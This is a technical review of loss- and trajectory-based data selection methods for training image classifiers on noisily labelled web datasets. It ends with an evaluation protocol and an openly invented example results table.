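In *Scale Efficient Training for Large Datasets*, Zhou, Gao and Wang (2025) criticize InfoBatch for always keeping images with above-average loss, even those too hard to be useful. Their method, SeTa, draws a random sample, sorts it by loss into groups from easiest to hardest, and trains on a window of neighbouring groups. With ten groups and a window of five, it trains on groups 1 to 5, then 2 to 6, and so on up to 6 to 10, then starts again at 1 to 5. In the last epochs, it trains on a random share of all the images. On clean CIFAR-100, SeTa discarded 70% of the images and reached 77.7% accuracy, against 79.3% for full training.

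On a noisy collection, SeTa's window could cause trouble each time it reaches the hardest groups. It then leaves out the easiest images, which are mostly correctly labelled, and SeTa does not rescale to make up for their absence.

*LACS* (Choi, 2026) drops the images on which the network is most confident, whether or not its predictions match their labels. On CIFAR-10, this cut the number of images used for updates by 29% and left accuracy practically unchanged.

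### AlignPrune's trajectory score

Qin, Yang and colleagues, a different team from InfoBatch's, built AlignPrune, a module that scores an image by how its loss changes over many epochs. This score replaces the loss in InfoBatch or SeTa. AlignPrune needs a reference set, a small group of images with trustworthy labels that the network does not train on. After each epoch, it computes the average loss on this set. An image's score is the Pearson correlation between its losses and these averages over the last 25 epochs. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in proportion, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they move in opposite directions.

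A window of five epochs shows how this works.

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference average | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | – |
| Easy image, correct label | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Hard image, correct label | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.99 |
| Mislabelled image | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | −0.82 |

Subtracting each row's mean from its entries gives 0.6, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.4 for the reference, and −0.4, 0, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 for the mislabelled image. Multiplying the pairs and adding the products gives −0.39. Dividing this by the vector lengths of both lists, 0.81 and 0.58, gives a score of −0.82.

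The hard image and the mislabelled one have almost the same average loss, 3.3 and 3.4, so ranking by loss would place them close together. The correlation depends only on the direction of the loss, not its size, so the hard image scores almost as high as the easy one. Qin, Yang and colleagues found the same separation in plots of real images. The loss curves of the hardest correctly labelled images overlapped with those of mislabelled images, but the correctly labelled images had clearly higher scores.

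InfoBatch then works as before, except that it drops images with below-average scores instead of below-average losses. Storing 25 losses for each of WebVision's 2.4 million images takes only about 240 megabytes. Windows of 4 to 50 epochs worked about equally well, but windows of two or three epochs were too short.

### Results on the CIFAR sets

Qin, Yang and colleagues compared static and dynamic rules on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, with CIFAR-100N's human errors and with several kinds of injected errors. The table shows accuracy at the end of training with 70% of the data discarded.

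| Wrong labels | Full training | Random, chosen once | Random, redrawn | InfoBatch | InfoBatch with AlignPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 69.7% | 75.2% | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| Human errors, 40% | 56.1% | 45.9% | 53.3% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Random, 20% | 71.4% | 56.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.2% |
| Random, 50% | 58.6% | 39.0% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 64.7% |
| Random, 80% | 39.8% | 15.8% | 41.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
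| Similar classes, 20% | 72.4% | 58.4% | 71.9% | 72.2% | 72.5% |
| Similar classes, 40% | 63.3% | 49.5% | 67.3% | 67.8% | 69.1% |
| Average gap to full training | – | −14.9 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +2.5 |

Training on a random subset chosen once scored 14.9 points lower on average than full training, while redrawing the subset every epoch scored 0.3 points higher. None of the selection rules compared here uses information about the images, so the whole difference comes from redrawing the subset.

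Redrawing probably beats full training for the same reason that early stopping can. It resembles training on everything for fewer epochs, which leaves less time to memorise wrong labels. The table reports accuracy at the end of training, when full training has had the most time to memorise them. The gains come from the three sets with the most injected errors. Redrawing was almost 3 points worse than full training with human errors and 3 points worse with clean labels. On CIFAR-10N and its injected variants, it was 2.1 points worse than full training on average, while a static random subset was 9.9 points worse.

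AlignPrune improves on plain InfoBatch most clearly when the labels contain human errors. With half the data discarded, it raised accuracy on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N by 4.7 points, from 77.7% to 82.4%. With 70% discarded, it added 3.3 points. Some of the improvement might come from the extra clean images in the reference set, so Qin, Yang and colleagues also used that set to adjust InfoBatch's loss threshold. This barely helped, which suggests that the trajectory matters more than the additional data.

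Still, a static rule that detects wrong labels can come close to a dynamic one. DUAL, the score based on fluctuating predictions, reached 57.9% on the human errors with 70% discarded, against AlignPrune's 58.3%, and 80.4% against 81.0% on the noisiest CIFAR-10N. It did far worse with 80% random errors, at 19.9% against 42.8%. Prune4ReL, used as a static baseline with ordinary training, reached only 46.2% on the human errors.

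AlignPrune's advantage also shrinks when the training method corrects labels. With SOP+ and 70% of the data discarded, InfoBatch reached 65.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100N, which has human labelling errors, and AlignPrune raised this to 66.0%. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, AlignPrune was half a percentage point behind. Label correction can already fix the labels of many images that a better score would remove.

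### Results on ImageNet and web collections

Qin, Yang and colleagues trained six recent networks of different types and sizes on ImageNet-1K. With clean labels, all the methods performed practically equally. With 20% injected label errors, InfoBatch was on average 0.7 points worse than full training, and AlignPrune was 0.6 points better.

The gains were smaller on the real web errors in mini-WebVision and Clothing-1M, where AlignPrune beat plain InfoBatch by 0.5 points on average. Such a small lead could easily come from variation between runs, and these collections are the closest to what someone with a new web collection would face. The networks on Clothing-1M had already trained on ImageNet and then ran for only ten epochs, so the score used a window of five epochs and the networks had little time to memorise errors.

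Training with SeTa collapsed on both collections, so there are no results for it. The missing rescaling may be part of the reason. SeTa failed similarly on CIFAR-10 with 80% random label errors and 70% of the data discarded, reaching 30.4% accuracy against 65.6% for training on the full dataset. Replacing the loss with AlignPrune's score raised SeTa's accuracy to 58.0%.

If many web errors follow a pattern, that would also explain the modest gain on web data. AlignPrune relies on the loss on wrongly labelled images moving differently from the loss on clean images. In the example of the loggerhead birds labelled as turtles, the network learns the wrong label early, so the birds' loss would fall along with the reference loss and they would score high. A clean reference set doesn't help because it shows only the overall trend, not which birds are mislabelled.

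### When discarding more aggressively helps

Qin, Yang and colleagues also raised *r*, the probability of dropping a low-scoring image, from 0.5 to 1.0. As *r* rose, accuracy fell on clean labels but improved under every kind of label noise they tested.

The rescaling explains the reversal. At *r* = 0.5, a low-scoring image is kept half the time and counts double when kept, so its average weight is the same as in full training, even if its label is wrong. AlignPrune's scores may identify the mislabelled images well, but the rescaling restores their influence. Qin, Yang and colleagues present the unbiased gradient as an advantage, but in a noisy collection that gradient includes the effect of the wrong labels. It is therefore unclear why AlignPrune helps as much as it does at *r* = 0.5.

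At *r* = 1, all the low-scoring images are dropped, so none remain to be given extra weight. This biases training against useful images when the labels are clean, which is the problem InfoBatch was designed to avoid, but it helps when the labels are noisy because many of the low-scoring images are mislabelled. The choice of *r* should therefore depend on the noise rate, with a low value and rescaling for a clean collection and a value near 1 for one with many wrong labels, provided that the score separates wrong labels from right ones.

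A high *r* also makes dynamic selection behave more like static selection. A dropped image gets no new loss, so its old score tends to keep it out until the final epochs, which use the whole collection, including all the wrong labels. The final epochs made InfoBatch more stable on clean data, but Qin, Yang and colleagues kept them in all their tests, so it is unclear whether training on a noisy collection would work better without these epochs.

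### How clean the reference set has to be

For most web collections, somebody would have to create the reference set by checking labels. On the CIFAR sets, Qin, Yang and colleagues used 10,000 images by default, which would be a lot of work to check. When they reduced the set to ten images, accuracy stayed comparable under almost every kind of noise. It dropped slightly with 80% random errors, but 20 images were enough to fix that. A few images are enough because the score depends only on the general course of the loss, which they can show even though ten images can't represent 100 classes.

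They also tried taking the reference images from the noisy training set, which avoids the need for checked labels. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100N with human labeling errors.

| Source of the reference set | 10,000 images | 1,000 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with clean labels | 56.8% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Small-loss selection | 56.0% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| Moderate selection | 56.5% | 56.4% | 55.9% |
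| Random training images | 53.7% | 54.1% | 53.8% |

The subsets from small-loss and Moderate selection worked as well as clean labels, while using random training images lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The accuracies in this comparison are lower than AlignPrune's main results with human labeling errors, which ranged from 58% to 61% with InfoBatch, so they are best compared only with each other.

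The easy images that small-loss selection favours do no harm in a reference set, which only needs labels that are mostly right. When Qin, Yang and colleagues added wrong labels to a clean reference set, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 56.2% at a noise rate of 30%, and to 53.7% at 40%. A random sample of mini-WebVision would have about 30% wrong labels, close to the point where accuracy began to fall faster. The images that people checked to estimate the noise rate are safer, since the correctly labelled ones already form a reference set. They must stay out of training, and are best drawn from many classes, because Qin, Yang and colleagues did not test a reference set whose images were of a different kind from the training images.

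### Limiting how often an image returns

A dynamic rule can still choose nearly the same images every time. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) calls this a sample monopoly. It shows that when a rule selects some images more often than others, the average gradient is a weighted version of the full gradient, and each image's weight is proportional to how often it is selected. Loss-based rules select mislabelled images more often and so give them extra weight.

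The method in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* scores images by the visual patterns they contain. It prefers images with common patterns early in training and moves towards rarer ones later. From each score it subtracts a penalty,

λ × ln(1 + *u*),

where *u* is the number of times the image has already been used and λ is 0.2 by default. If one image scores 0.3 higher than another that has never been used, it loses its lead after four uses, since 0.2 × ln 5 is 0.32. The penalty grows slowly, however. With the largest possible lead of 1, an image could come up 148 times before an unused one overtook it.

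On clean CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 reached 79.1% accuracy with the full method and 76.4% without the penalty for reusing images. Using the penalty alone, which means picking the least-used images, gave 78.1%. So most of the benefit came from rotating through the collection, much like redrawing random subsets without repeats.

The noise test used CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels randomly wrong and trained on 30% of the images per epoch. The method reached 60.9% accuracy, against 55.7% for InfoBatch. But it lost 14.8 points compared with clean labels, while InfoBatch lost only 8.1, so its lead came from higher accuracy on clean labels, not from greater resistance to noise. The InfoBatch baseline was also weak, reaching 63.8% on clean labels when the same paper lists 76.5% for it elsewhere with a smaller network. In the AlignPrune experiments, redrawing a random 30% of the images each epoch reached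 70.2% at the same noise rate, also with a smaller network.

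## Testing whether a selection rule withstands real web noise

The results so far vary with the kind of label error, the share of images kept and the training method. Anyone using a selection rule on a new web collection should therefore test it there first, or at least on errors of the same kind.

### A protocol in five steps

1. Draw a uniform subset of the same size as the rule's and train on both in the same way.
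2. Repeat the whole comparison with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's starting parameters and the order of its images.
3. Compare the accuracies at the end of training, not in the best epoch.
4. Give both sides the same total computing, including the cost of scoring and tuning.
5. Measure accuracy on images whose labels people have checked.

The uniform subset belongs in every column of a results table, because a rule can beat it in one column and lose to it in the next. Qin, Yang and colleagues, who developed AlignPrune, tested many static rules on CIFAR-100 with its official labels and with the human labeling errors in CIFAR-100N. The table shows some of their accuracies with 70% of the images kept.

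| Rule | Official labels | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform selection | 73.8% | 53.3% |
| Margin | 75.4% | 48.0% |
| Small-loss | 71.3% | 58.0% |
| Moderate | 73.2% | 52.1% |
| DUAL | 78.1% | 58.8% |

The margin rule beat uniform selection by 1.6 points on the official labels but trailed it by 5.3 points on the human errors. Small-loss selection trailed uniform selection on the official labels but beat it on the human errors. Testing only on the official labels is therefore not enough, and neither is testing on one noisy collection, because small-loss selection also changes rank between CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

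For dynamic rules, "the same size" has to mean the same number of images trained on, because rules with the same pruning probability can drop different numbers of images. With the same pruning probability, InfoBatch dropped an average of 28.8% of the images per epoch, and its AlignPrune version dropped 32.9%.

Repeated runs matter because many reported gains are about one percentage point. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, three runs per method can reliably detect only differences above 1.1 points. Ten runs lower this threshold to about 0.5. Noisy labels can make the variation much larger. In tests by Wei and colleagues, ordinary training on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N had a standard deviation of 1.55 points, which raises the three-run threshold to 3.5 points. Each run should also use a new uniform subset and a newly trained scoring network, because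 both add variation.

### Best epoch or final epoch

Many papers report the highest accuracy that a network reached in any epoch. They pick that epoch using the test images, which someone with a new collection could not do. Reporting the highest accuracy can also reverse the ranking of methods. The next table comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained networks from random parameters on photographs in which 40% of the labels were real web errors. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The simple version of MentorNet used here keeps images whose loss is below a moving threshold, and MentorMix adds mixup to it.

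| Method | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.5% | 54.7% |
| Dropout | 66.1% | 53.0% |
| MentorNet | 63.9% | 56.5% |
| MentorMix | 66.0% | 64.7% |

Dropout ranks first and MentorNet last when methods are compared at their best epoch, but by the end of training dropout is last, almost 12 points behind MentorMix. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) also found a substantial gap between its two accuracy figures for some methods, and attributes it to overfitting wrong labels late in training.

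Final accuracy also favours any rule that removes wrong labels, because a long schedule gives ordinary training the most time to memorise them. A fair compromise is to choose the stopping epoch on one set of images with checked labels and report accuracy on another.

### Counting the cost of scoring

A static rule requires training a network on the whole collection before selecting any images. Suppose this scoring takes 30 epochs, as it did when Park and colleagues selected from CIFAR-100N, and the main training runs for 200 epochs on 30% of the images. Together they take 30 + 0.3 × 200, or 90 passes through the collection. Uniform selection needs no scoring, so the same 90 passes allow 200 epochs on 45% of the images.

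In the AlignPrune experiments, small-loss selection with 30% of CIFAR-100N reached 49.8% accuracy, 3.9 points more than a uniform sample of the same size. This lead disappears when the compute used for scoring is counted. The equivalent uniform sample is then 45% of the images, which would have reached roughly 50%, since a uniform 50% reached 51.8%. DUAL keeps its lead under the same comparison. If its scoring takes 50 epochs, the equivalent uniform sample is 55% of the images, but even a uniform 70% reached only 53.3%, compared with 57.9% for DUAL with 30% kept.

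Kaddour and colleagues found that the same accounting weakened the case for RHO-LOSS on language tasks. The accounting should also include tuning. If somebody tries five cut-offs for a rule, they should also try five values of, say, the learning rate for the uniform baseline. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) describes a method that was competitive on other collections but did badly on CIFAR-10, and attributes this to settings that did not carry over.

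### Why injected errors are a weak stand-in

Experimenters often inject errors because they then know exactly which labels are wrong. Jiang and colleagues list three ways in which web errors differ from injected ones. Wrongly labelled web pictures tend to look like the class named in the label. The errors also depend on the individual picture, so a Honda Civic photographed from the side is more likely to be labelled "Honda Accord" than one photographed from the front. Finally, many of the pictures are outliers, such as flies labelled as ladybirds.

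Jiang and colleagues made the first controlled comparison of web label errors and injected ones. They started from Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 of ImageNet's classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. For each class they searched Google with the class name and with the existing training pictures, and three to five people judged whether each result fitted its label. The annotators disagreed on only 11% of the images. To create a given noise rate, the team replaced that share of the original pictures with mislabelled web pictures or, for the injected version, switched the same share of labels. The table gives final accuracy after ordinary training from random parameters.

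| Wrong labels | Mini-ImageNet, injected | Mini-ImageNet, web | Cars, injected | Cars, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.8% | 68.5% | 89.9% | 90.8% |
| 20% | 58.0% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| 40% | 43.5% | 54.7% | 37.2% | 76.9% |
| 60% | 26.0% | 49.0% | 6.8% | 66.2% |
| 80% | 14.0% | 39.8% | 1.3% | 43.0% |

(The two Mini-ImageNet sets differ at 0% probably because the injected one has 60,000 images and the web one 50,000.)

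Web errors did far less damage than injected errors but were harder to filter out. With half the labels wrong, MentorNet raised final accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by 21 points when the errors were injected and by 6 points when they came from the web. Someone who tested it only on injected errors would therefore expect more than three times the benefit it gave on web errors. Jiang and colleagues tuned each method's settings at every noise rate using clean validation images, so even the 6-point gain is optimistic for a user without such images.

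Studies of text classification have found similar results. *NoisywikiHow* (2023) reports that a model generalised much better under real errors than under injected ones at the same noise rate, and that many methods reduced the harm from injected errors but not from real ones. In *AlleNoise* (2024), methods also performed differently on real errors than on several kinds of injected errors. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* found smaller gains on real collections for every method it tested. It suggests that real errors lie closer to the boundary between classes, where they are harder to detect but move the boundary less.

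Wei and colleagues found, by contrast, that human labelling errors did more harm than injected ones. They injected errors into CIFAR-10 at the same rates of confusion between classes as their annotators' errors, so the two versions differed only in which pictures were mislabelled. In the noisiest version, ordinary training scored 9.0 points lower with the human errors than with the injected ones. On CIFAR-100 the difference was 1.2 points. They also criticise how Jiang and colleagues built their datasets, because human intervention may disturb the natural pattern of errors.

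I think the two results are compatible. 

The CIFAR annotators mostly confused similar classes, and each mistake teaches the network something false about two classes it will be tested on. Many web errors are outliers, and a fly labelled "ladybird" doesn't conflict with any correctly labelled image if no class covers flies. DivideMix scored nearly the same on both kinds of CIFAR error (0.3 points apart in the noisiest version), so the training method can also hide the difference.

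Injected errors can make a selection rule look better or worse than it would on real web noise. On CIFAR-100N's human errors, the Moderate rule was 1.2 points behind uniform selection with 70% of the images kept. With 50% random errors, it was 21 points behind (30.2% against 51.1%). *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) corrupted images in known ways and had a varied pool of voters label them. Co-teaching and DivideMix failed on these labels in ways they did not at comparable noise rates when the errors came from unreliable raters.

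Papers also define injected errors differently. If an experimenter redraws 40% of the labels at random from all ten classes, a tenth of the redrawn labels land on the correct class again, so only 36% of all labels are wrong. The actual share of wrong labels may therefore differ between two papers that both report 40% noise.

### Noise or a change of image source

When web pictures replace some of a dataset's original pictures, a network trained on the result may do worse on the test images because of wrong labels or because web pictures look different. To check this, Jiang and colleagues built sets entirely from web pictures, with correct and incorrect labels, so that the source stayed the same at every noise rate. On Mini-ImageNet, with training from random parameters, the standard deviation of final accuracy across the ten noise rates was 19.5 points for injected errors, 8.8 for the original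 web version and 6.8 for the web-only version. Mixing sources therefore did not explain the milder effect of web errors.

In AlexNet tests on WebVision and ImageNet-1K, Li and colleagues found that each network did best on validation images from the source it was trained on. Accuracy averaged 56.9% on the same source and 50.1% on the other, a gap of 6.8 points, which is more than most selection rules gain over uniform selection. The network trained on WebVision lost 9.5 points when tested on ImageNet's images (from 57.03% to 47.55%), and the one trained on ImageNet-1K lost 4.2 points when tested on WebVision's (from 56.79% to 52.58%). Li and colleagues attribute the larger loss to WebVision's noisier labels, but these tests cannot separate that effect from differences between the images. WebVision's Google images usually show the object clearly against a plain background, its Flickr images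 show varied scenes in which the object may be small, and ImageNet's images show it clearly against diverse backgrounds.

A selection rule can change the share of images from each website without removing any wrong labels. A rule that favors plain backgrounds will keep more Google images, and its accuracy may rise on one validation set and fall on the other. Counting the selected images from each website takes minutes and shows any such shift. Reporting accuracy on both validation sets also helps, and testing on a third collection is more neutral. When Li and colleagues used the two networks' embeddings to classify Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, accuracy was 70.43% for the WebVision network and 70.44% for the ImageNet-1K network.

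### What mini-WebVision leaves out

Mini-WebVision keeps 50 of the 1,000 classes, all of them fish, birds, amphibians or reptiles, and drops the Flickr pictures, which make up 60% of the full collection. It leaves out both "tractor", the cleanest class in the audit, and "lighter", the noisiest, so it is a weak test of how a rule handles extreme differences in noise between classes.

Mini-WebVision seems to understate how much accuracy drops when a model trained on web images is tested on images from another source. When Jiang and colleagues trained MentorMix on the full WebVision collection, it scored 67.5% on ImageNet's validation images and 74.3% on WebVision's, a gap of 6.8 points. When they trained it on mini-WebVision, the gap was 3.1 points (72.9% against 76.0%).

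The test is also small. It has 50 validation images for each of 50 classes, or 2,500 in total, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of 1.6 points. For a single class the margin is 11 points. A better test requiring similar computation would draw 50 classes at random from the full list and include images from both websites. It would have about 122,000 training images on average, roughly twice as many as mini-WebVision. A second random draw would show how much the result depends on the choice of classes.

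### Copies of test images in the training set

Web pictures get copied from site to site, so a test image may also appear in the training set. To remove such copies, Li and colleagues deleted 5,000 training images, which they chose by shrinking every image to 128 × 128 pixels, compressing it to 500 numbers and measuring its distance from WebVision's validation and test images. Deleting a fixed number may leave some copies behind, and distances of this kind can miss cropped or recoloured pictures. They describe no such check against ImageNet's validation images, which also came from the web, so anyone who tests on those should search for copies again.

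Copies of test images in the collection can distort a comparison between rules. Suppose 5% of the test images have a copy in the collection, and a network classifies an image correctly 75% of the time without the copy and always with it. A uniform 20% subset contains about a fifth of the copies, which adds 0.25 points to its accuracy. A rule that keeps all of them gains 1.25 points, so one point of its lead over the uniform subset comes from the copies.

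### Tuning on noisy validation labels

Most selection rules have settings that someone has to choose. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* notes that the only validation set available is typically noisy, because a clean one requires manual labelling, so it tunes its own classifiers on noisy data.

With random errors this works tolerably well. If a share η of the validation labels is wrong, the errors are spread evenly over *K* classes, and the network's mistakes have nothing to do with them, a network with true accuracy *a* scores

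(1 − η)*a* + η(1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1).

With ten classes and η = 40%, networks with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 54.4% and 48.9%. The better network still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, so the comparison needs more images.

Web errors violate the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated. When loggerhead birds are labelled as turtles in the validation set, a network that has learned this error scores higher on those images than one that has avoided it. Tuning would then favour settings that let the search engine's mislabelled images into the training data.

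The images checked to estimate the noise rate can also be used for tuning and testing. Checking 40 images in each of 50 classes gives 2,000, of which about 1,320 would have correct labels at WebVision's noise rate. Half of these can be used for tuning and half for the final test, provided that all of them stay out of training. At an accuracy of 75%, each half has a margin of error of 3.3 points, which is enough to detect a serious failure but not to rank rules that perform similarly. The tuning and test images must also be kept separate. For collections with an official validation split, Qin, Yang and colleagues used that split as AlignPrune's clean reference set, but researchers usually report WebVision results on the same split. The reference set affects training only through an average loss, so any advantage from this overlap is probably tiny, but using separate images would rule it out.

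### Reading an invented results table

The numbers in the next table are invented. The rule keeps 30% of a web collection with 50 classes and 34% wrong labels. Scoring takes 30 epochs, and training then takes 100.

| Measurement | Rule | Uniform selection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean benchmark, final epoch, five seeds | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Same benchmark with 20% random errors | 63.5% | 62.0% |
| Web collection, best epoch, one seed | 70.2% | 69.4% |
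| Web collection, final epoch, five seeds | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| Same, with equal computing | 64.9% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet validation, final epoch, five seeds | 58.0% | 62.9% |
| Web collection, unchecked validation labels | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Wrong labels among 300 checked images from the subset | 47% | 34% |

A paper that printed only the first three rows would report that the rule wins on clean data, on data with injected errors and on web data. The third row is weak evidence. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points for the rule and 0.6 for uniform selection, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.0, so a lead of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance.

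Over five seeds, the rule's final-epoch accuracy is 2.9 points below that of uniform selection at equal subset size, with a margin of error of about 1 point. The rule's accuracy also fell by more than 5 points after its best epoch, as expected if the network was memorising wrong labels. The rule uses 30 + 0.3 × 100, or 60 passes through the collection. With the same amount of computing, uniform selection can train on 60% of the images, and the gap widens to 5.2 points. On ImageNet's images, the gap at equal subset size grows from 2.9 to 4.9 points, so the rule's subset may also contain more images peculiar to the web source.

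The unchecked validation labels would have hidden this, because the rule beats uniform selection by 2.8 points on them. About 66% of those labels are correct, so a network with 64.9% accuracy should get roughly 42.8 points from the correct ones. The other 10.1 points must come from reproducing about 30% of the wrong labels. The same calculation for uniform selection gives 16%.

The last row shows why the rule failed. The share of wrong labels is 13 percentage points higher in the rule's subset than in the uniform one, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Checking this requires looking at 600 pictures but no training beyond the scoring, so it makes sense to do it first.
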